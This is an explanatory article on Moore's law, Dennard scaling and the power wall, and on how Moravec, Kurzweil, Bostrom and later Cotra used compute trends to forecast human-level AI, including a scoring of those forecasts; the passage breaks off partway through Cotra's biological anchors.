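# Moore's law as an assumption in AI forecasting, and the limits of hardware scaling

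## What Moore's law says and why it held for so long

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on the most economical computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who published a first version in 1965 while head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The law describes the chip industry's record, not a principle of physics. People have nonetheless extrapolated the trend for decades to estimate when computers would match human intelligence, and many current forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) still assume some rate at which computing gets cheaper.

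### Transistors, wafers and nodes

A transistor is an electronic switch. The voltage at one terminal, the gate, determines whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors into a circuit that computes a simple function, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, and build processors from very many such circuits. An integrated circuit, or chip, is one piece of silicon that holds the transistors and the wiring between them.

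Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that was about an inch across in 1965 and is 300 millimetres across in modern factories. Manufacturers print the circuits with light, a process called photolithography, and cut each finished wafer into many identical chips. As Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* describes, engineers coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and project light onto it through a patterned plate. They then wash away the areas the light has softened and etch the silicon underneath. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, explains that optics between the plate and the wafer shrink the pattern. Other equipment fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which creates the transistors. One exposure prints a huge number of transistors at once, so a finer pattern gives more of them for little extra work.

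Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that critics of integrated circuits in the early 1960s commonly objected that yields would be too low. Only 10 to 20% of individual transistors came out well. Critics reasoned that, at 20% each, a circuit of eight transistors would work with a probability of 0.2⁸, or less than three times in a million. This calculation assumes that faults affect each transistor independently and that manufacturing never improves.

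A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as N3 or N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Node names once referred to a length on the chip, but they stopped doing so long ago. Most critical features of a "7-nanometre" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, characterises a node by the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates and the spacing between neighbouring wires. Multiplying these two distances gives roughly the smallest area that a transistor can occupy.

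### The cost curve of 1965

When *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the semiconductor business, the military was the main buyer of integrated circuits, and a circuit on one chip cost much more than the same circuit wired from separate parts. Moore wanted to persuade readers that the single chip would become the cheaper option.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his argument on a curve of cost per component against the number of components on a chip. For simple chips, the curve slopes down because adding components spreads the cost of the same piece of silicon and package over more of them. For complex chips, it slopes up because more components mean more chances of a fatal fault, and the cost of scrapped chips adds to the cost of working ones. In 1965, the minimum between the two slopes was at about 50 components per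 chip.

A toy model, simpler than anything in Moore's article, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that a chip costs a fixed sum C to make and that each component has a small chance d of a fault that ruins the chip. A chip with n components then works with a probability of about e^(−dn), and each component on a working chip costs C × e^(dn) / n. That cost is lowest when n = 1/d, so a minimum at 50 components corresponds to a fault rate of 2%. If engineers halve the fault rate, the best number of components doubles and the cost of each one halves. Better manufacturing therefore moves the minimum to the right and downward, as in Moore's graph.

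The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. He predicted that by 1975 components would be cheapest on a chip with 65,000 of them. He had little evidence: a single transistor from 1959, a few Fairchild products, and a device with about sixty components that was still in the laboratory. Moore later called the forecast "a pretty long extrapolation" in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997).

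Moore checked that the projection was physically possible. Existing tolerances allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit into a quarter of a square inch. He also saw no fundamental barrier to yields of 100%, which required only engineering effort that nobody yet had a reason to make. He noted that heat could be managed because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and that smaller dimensions let a circuit run faster at the same power per unit of area. His point about smaller dimensions anticipated the physics that sustained the trend for the next forty years.

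### The revision of 1975

Component counts stayed close to the predicted line. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth into its sources to judge how long it could last. Sixteen yearly doublings from the single transistor of 1959 give a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components.

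Gains from cleverer design were about to run out. Intel's newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, packed their elements almost as tightly as geometry allowed, and Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four. Further growth would have to come from bigger chips and finer lines. He predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components on a chip would double every two years instead of every year. The slowdown came immediately. Moore had predicted a later date because he expected several more generations of charge-coupled memories, but they turned out to lose data when alpha particles from their packaging struck them.

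Moore's factors also give a more exact figure than "two years". Of the sixteen doublings in sixteen years, chip area contributed 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.7. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 21 months. Moore got two years by rounding cleverness up to half of the total. The Los Angeles Times gives an average of 21 months for the three decades after 1975. *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors that Stanford's VLSI Research Group assembled, shows a 16,000-fold rise in transistor count over the 25 years after Intel's 80386 processor of 1985, or one doubling every 21 or 22 months.

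The match was this close partly by luck, because the mix of causes changed. In those 25 years the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, which accounts for twelve of the fourteen doublings, while chips grew less than threefold.

Extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed doubling period. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components on a chip by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Over thirty years, the factors are about a billion and about 33,000.

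### What people mistake for the law

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose from a few megahertz in the 1970s to gigahertz in the early 2000s. Transistor counts were climbing at the same time, and many people came to treat the two as one trend. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* attributes many claims that the law has ended to this confusion, because readers saw that performance per chip had stopped doubling on schedule and concluded that transistor counts had stopped doubling too.

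Moore told Scientific American that he never gave the popular figure of 18 months for the doubling period. In an interview with Engineer Live, he credited it to Dave House, who worked at Intel. The figure referred to computing power. Doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 100 over ten years, three times as much as doubling every two years.

Price per transistor is a separate curve, which Moore drew by dividing the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it shipped. By the mid-2000s the average price had fallen to about one ten-millionth of a dollar. The two curves moved together for decades because the price of finished silicon hardly changed. Moore put it at around a billion dollars an acre, or 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. When the price per area is constant, doubling the number of transistors in that area halves the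 price of each one.

The historical figures fit this account. Dick James of TechInsights writes in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that early nodes cut linear dimensions by 30%, which doubled density, and that cost per transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year. A price that halves with every node falls by 21% a year if nodes arrive every three years and by 29% if they arrive every two. But the constant price of silicon was an economic condition of that period, and it can change while density keeps rising. Intel's *Press Kit* obscures this by defining the law as a doubling "with minimal rise in cost", which makes the price trend part of the law.

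The most important quantity for AI is how much computation a dollar buys. Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, such as 1.5 × 2.25, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation, and energy efficiency is FLOP per joule. For example, a hypothetical chip that costs $20,000, performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts has a price-performance of 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar and an energy efficiency of a trillion FLOP per joule.

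Computing performance does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. Engineers at Intel had a rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, that doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about half. Better design can also speed up a chip without any improvement in manufacturing. *CPU DB*, a Stanford study, separated the two influences and found that faster transistors and better processor design had contributed almost equally to performance gains. Price-performance can therefore improve faster or slower than Moore's law.

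### Dennard scaling

Every transistor gives off heat, so without a way to limit it, packing ever more of them into the same area would eventually have melted the chip. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and five colleagues showed how to avoid this. Under their rule, Dennard scaling, a smaller transistor also needs less voltage and less power, so power per unit of chip area stays constant. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for the decades of growth in transistor counts.

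The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the derivation, which begins by dividing every dimension of the transistor and the voltage by the same factor, k.

- Each transistor covers 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
- Capacitance, the charge a circuit needs per volt, is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. It changes by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
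- Current also falls by k. The time to switch is capacitance times voltage divided by current, which comes to 1/k, so the clock can run k times faster.
- The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, and falls to 1/k³. The transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls to 1/k².

Power density is the number of transistors per unit of area times the power of each, so it changes by a factor of k² × 1/k² = 1, which means it stays constant. Engineers typically shrank dimensions by a factor of k = 1.4 per generation. Each new generation then had twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster, for the same power and at about the same cost per chip. Energy efficiency, which rises with k³, improved by a factor of 2.7.

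Moore's law held for so long largely because smaller transistors cost less, ran faster and used less power, so chipmakers did not have to trade one benefit for another. Competition also pushed them to keep up. Moore observed that a firm that fell behind the leading node suffered in both cost and performance, which he considered catastrophic in that business, and companies came to treat the trend as a schedule to keep.

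Real chips followed Dennard's recipe only loosely. Processors ran at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, whatever their dimensions, because the other parts of a computer used 5 volts. Once the voltage began to fall, it fell more slowly than feature size in the Stanford data. Designers also raised clock speeds much faster than the transistors alone would have allowed by pipelining, which splits the handling of each instruction into short stages, like an assembly line. The 80386 had two stages and the late Pentium 4 had more than thirty. Power density rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, whereas following Dennard's recipe exactly would have kept it flat.

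### Why voltage stopped falling, and what followed

A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height engineers call the threshold voltage. Electrons vary in thermal energy, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier, which causes leakage. The spread of their energies depends on temperature. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Lowering them to 300 millivolts would multiply leakage by roughly 100,000.

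Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage would have slowed the circuit, because a transistor's current depends on the gap between the two. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reported that supply voltages had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre node. Dennard had noted in his original paper that thermal voltage does not scale, but this did not matter for about thirty years.

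Once the voltage is fixed, the same arithmetic gives very different results. The table shows the change from one generation to the next, with the value for k = 1.4 in brackets.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² (2.0) | k² (2.0) | k² (2.0) |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ (0.36) | 1/k (0.71) | 1/k (0.71) |
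| Power per transistor | 1/k² (0.51) | 1 | 1/k (0.71) |
| Power density | 1 | k² (2.0) | k (1.4) |

Power density doubles with every node if designers keep raising the clock speed, and still rises by 40% if they hold it constant. Energy efficiency now improves by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7. After five generations, the idealised gain is about 5-fold instead of 156-fold.

The National Research Council put the practical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and the fastest processors were already close to it. By about 2005 designers had hit this limit, known in the industry as the power wall. They stopped deepening pipelines, clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, and designers used the extra transistors from each new node to add processor cores to the same chip.

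Several modest cores use less energy than one very fast core. Engineers at Intel found that, after correcting for differences in manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 was about six times faster than the much older 486 but consumed 23 times the power. Six cores like the 486 would match its speed on about a quarter of the power if the work divided evenly among them. Much software does not divide that way, and a program whose every step depends on the previous one gains nothing from a second core. Until then, new hardware had made old programs faster without changes to their code. Now programmers had to rewrite their code to benefit from the extra cores.

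Adding cores also leaves the voltage unchanged. The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that power would limit even many-core systems within a decade, and urged designers to look beyond general-purpose processors. Chips built for a single application were already roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors made with similar technology.

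## The early argument from cheaper computers to human-level AI

From the 1970s a few researchers extrapolated the falling price of computation to estimate when machines would match human intelligence. The best known of them is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can estimate how many operations per second a computer needs to do the work of a human brain.
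2. The price trend gives the year in which a computer of that power will cost no more than a human worker.
3. AI improves at the pace at which researchers can afford faster hardware.
4. Human-level AI will therefore arrive around that year.

### Moravec's calculation

Drawing on his work on computer vision, Moravec (1976) estimated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations every second to an image of a million points. One such operation took at least 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which made the machine 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered his estimate of the gap to 100,000-fold because a program could skip operations that a given picture did not need. He concluded that electronics could close even a millionfold gap in ten years.

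Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his early forecast had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a million microprocessors wired together for a few billion dollars. The money never came, and his later forecasts relied on hardware becoming cheaper. His 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. It projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expressed the estimate in machines of the day, equating the retina to one Cray 2 supercomputer and the whole brain to ten thousand.

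Moravec (1998) gave the fullest version of this argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He based it on the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

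- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the approximate ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is ten times the 1988 estimate, because Moravec now scaled up by volume instead of by the number of neurons.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a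 hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

Moravec also estimated that a computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory to match the brain, assuming one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). That is one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers had kept throughout their history.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS but cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would dedicate one to imitating a single person. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. From this he concluded that $1,000 machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

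The projected date depends on the doubling period. Moravec put the computers that ran AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. The remaining 200,000-fold increase requires 17.6 doublings, which would be complete in about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

Moravec later became more cautious. In a 2008 version of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS and expected the remaining 10,000-fold gap to close in "about 20 or 30 years". That takes 13.3 doublings, so he was now assuming one every 18 to 27 months. In 1999, when the gap was still a millionfold, he had also written of two or three more decades. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040.

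### Kurzweil and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same calculation part of a theory of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology evolves, and that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. In his account, any one technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new one then takes over and growth continues. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines built since 1900. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the plot, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it.

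His mathematical model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computing power in use, and that spending on computers grows exponentially. Computing power per dollar would grow exponentially at a fixed rate if spending were constant, but because spending rises in the model, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The formula he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and under 11 months by 2025.

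This result depends on the assumption about knowledge, which implies that a thousand times more computing power produces new chip-making knowledge a thousand times faster, however many of the easy improvements engineers have already made. If ideas get harder to find, growth is slower than the formula predicts, even if a new technology always replaces the old one.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. Under his model, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he wrote "around 2020".

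Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, and expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he predicted the hardware for 2020 and the software for around 2030. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but never shows that it will be complete when the hardware is ready.

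In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave a range for the computing power needed to match the human brain. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately. With 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, this gave about 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to a decade longer for access.

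Bostrom used "Moore's law" to mean the trend in computing power per dollar, and thought it had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years. In his paper he made a case for expecting superhuman AI by 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put the probability below 50%.

### Whose computer sets the pace

Without the premise about pace, the argument predicts only when the hardware will be available. Moravec supported the premise with a history of AI budgets. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the typical machine available to AI researchers cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 later that decade. Budgets fell as fast as computers improved, so the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. In the 1990s budgets stopped falling and computing power rose to hundreds of MIPS.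 Programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars across the country soon followed.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), asking whether the pace depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the best one, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had owned a fast machine before 1990. Hanson recalled, however, that some laboratories had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors.

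Moravec had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but his robot-mapping program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors spent so long exchanging data. The workstation on his desk delivered 20. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would, in principle, multiply the computing power at each by 100, which he equated to a lead of about seven years. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, concentrating the equipment would speed up progress even after such a cut, since the surviving sites would still have ten times as much computing power each.

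Moravec then built a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a 100-MIPS computer that costs another $100,000. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, relative to the start | Year in which their hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
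| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Concentrating the hardware a hundredfold saves only six years, because each doubling saves one year. Moravec also doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Progress needed luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, an equation for how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

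Hanson's other objection was that Moravec took his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided precisely because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. These researchers worked instead on problems where they believed programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers would not obviously help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether that knowledge would accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

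Later developments supported Moravec's view on knowledge. Developers of language models obtain it by training neural networks on huge collections of text, so overcoming a shortage of knowledge became largely a matter of getting enough data and computing power. These developments supported neither man's simplest view of whose computer matters. The most capable systems came from the few organisations with the largest machines, but those organisations also employed many researchers.

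### How much computation the brain needs

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in the same peer commentary, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because the retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also thought Moravec should have scaled up by the number of neurons. The retina has 10⁸ neurons and Sandberg gave the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹², a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000. That ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, which would make Moravec's estimate one or two orders of magnitude too large, not too small as Sandberg concluded.

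Sandberg's own method gave 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He grouped the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. He assumed that each link carries 100 signals per second and that each signal takes one instruction.

Moravec defended volume as the better measure, since evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice as large. He admitted that the retina might be more efficient than other neural tissue, because it is so important to survival, or less efficient, because it has to stay transparent. He rejected counting signals between neurons, because what matters is the result of a computation, not the number of switching events behind it.

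The most thorough later review is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

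The retina turned out to be harder to imitate than Moravec assumed. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), points out that it also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies a retina estimate by 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina estimate then gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, and the neural-network estimates give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

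Carlsmith relied more on counting signals. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he thought would plausibly cover learning as well. This range contains Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Bostrom's estimates, which mildly supports all of them but does not show which is right.

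Kurzweil argued that such disagreements matter little, because an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. His argument holds only while computing gets cheaper quickly. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year and 27 years at one every two years.

### Scoring the hardware forecasts

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed his lower figure by October 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had passed his upper figure by 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

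Moravec gave his forecast in MIPS, which counts instructions of every kind, whereas FLOP/s counts only floating-point operations. To convert between them, Grace (2015), for the research project AI Impacts, used a relationship observed across real computers: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. For 100 million MIPS, this gives about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The conversion is rough, since MIPS ratings vary with the test program and the design of the processor.

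In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100 chip delivered up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, so $1,000 bought 10¹³ FLOP/s, a third of Moravec's target. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, at $999. Its peak speed is about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, nearly twice the target. The card needs a computer around it, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth roughly $2,000 in 2025, enough to buy both, so Moravec's date for processing speed was right.

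The result depends on using a graphics chip. These chips reach their peak speed only when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, as neural networks do. An ordinary processor at that price is several times slower. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who also commented on the 1998 paper, objected that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helped, for example in graphics, but thought the advantage might not last.

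His memory forecast failed. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of its own memory, about 1/6,000 of the 100 million megabytes he thought the brain's work required. The ratio of one byte of memory for each operation per second no longer holds for these chips.

Kurzweil was much too optimistic about price. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his later forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, about a thousand times what the V100 offered for the same money. His 2001 forecast for 2023 was still 200 to 400 times too high in 2025, depending on whether we adjust for inflation. He had assumed that hardware designed for neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than conventional processors. Even if we multiply the graphics card's performance by 100 to allow for this, it falls short by a factor of two to four.

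| Forecast | Machine | Speed (operations per second) | Predicted date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower figure | Best supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Passed by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | Best supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Passed by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ (about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) | 2020s | Speed reached by 2025, memory far short |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2023 | 200 to 400 times short in 2025 |

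### Scoring the AI forecasts

If human-level AI required only enough hardware, it should have arrived well before the 2020s, because Moravec's price limit of $1,000 was far too low. Grace calculated that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour. A computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. By this standard, machines with Moravec's 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s were affordable long before 2015, when Grace put the cost of running one at about $3 an hour. Yet no AI of the time could do a typical person's job, so either the brain needs much more computation than Moravec estimated or the necessary software was missing.

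Moravec's timetable for robots failed early. In 2008 he expected that by 2010 robots with the mental power of a lizard would be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish. Later robots would learn like mice, then like monkeys, and finally reason like people. AI developed in nearly the opposite order. By late 2026 the strongest models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but no robot could match a person at ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home. Moravec had been more accurate in 1998, when he compared progress to a flood that would cover theorem proving and chess long before movement and hand-eye coordination. But he also expected social interaction to be among the last abilities machines would acquire, and fluent conversation came much sooner.

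No system had matched people across the full range of their abilities by late 2026, but some of the forecast's deadlines had not yet passed. Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test is 2029, and Moravec's date for a robot with human intellect is 2040.

The systems that have come closest to human-level AI were trained on computers costing far more than $1,000. Carlsmith quotes an estimate from 2020 that training a leading AI system could take a month of computing and cost $100 million, a hundred thousand times the price of Moravec's machine. Developers have since spent far more. David Villa had raised the idea of spending more in the 1998 commentary, asking why nobody would buy a large supercomputer for AI if human-level intelligence was almost within reach. Moravec answered that too few people believed it would pay off. He also saw little to gain from a crash programme, since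 money bought "merely linear increases" in computing power while waiting brought exponential ones. He did not expect spending to grow exponentially, although he thought commercial robotics might one day attract more investment than any government programme.

Kurzweil and Bostrom both looked to neuroscience for the software, and Bostrom guessed that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. Developers instead train the largest models with backpropagation, a method that adjusts a neural network's connections to reduce its errors. Bostrom had considered it unsuitable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Kurzweil came closer when he predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's books and journals.

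The original argument also needs the most correction on training, because a brain estimate describes the hardware needed to run a finished mind, not to train one. Moravec recognized this difference. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each machine. The gap can be much larger. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used brain estimates to calculate training compute instead of the price of a finished machine.

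## Later forecasts that split compute growth into money, hardware and algorithms

A developer who wants a larger training run can spend more money, buy hardware that computes more per dollar, or find a training method that needs less computation. The price of a $1,000 computer reflects only the hardware. Forecasters who wanted to know when someone could afford to train a human-level system therefore stopped reading the date off one price curve. They estimated three trends separately and multiplied them:

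effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, and equals spending on compute multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a method needs less compute to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If 2025 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

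FLOP per dollar measures the total computation a dollar buys over a chip's lifetime, whereas price-performance measures the peak speed it buys (FLOP/s per dollar). The chip in the earlier example delivers 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs for three years and does useful work at a third of its peak speed, each dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁰ × 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds × ⅓, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, before electricity costs. The two measures grow at the same rate as long as chip lifetimes and the share of peak speed that developers use stay constant.

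A forecast of this kind also needs an estimate of how much effective compute human-level AI requires. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount passes that requirement. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has this structure, as does the report that made the method well known.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. For each year, Cotra estimated the probability that some developer would be able and willing to pay to train such a system.

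Most of her work went into the required compute. Three of her six estimates, or anchors, start from the brain's computing speed:

- Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the median estimate for the brain, drawing on Carlsmith's work. She multiplied it by ten because she judged the neural networks of 2020 less efficient than brains, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- A network of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
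- Extrapolating from language models, such a network would need about 10¹³ training examples.
- Each example lasts H seconds, where H is the time the network must act before it gets useful feedback. Training therefore takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP. Cotra worked with full probability distributions, which centre on about 10³⁰ × H.

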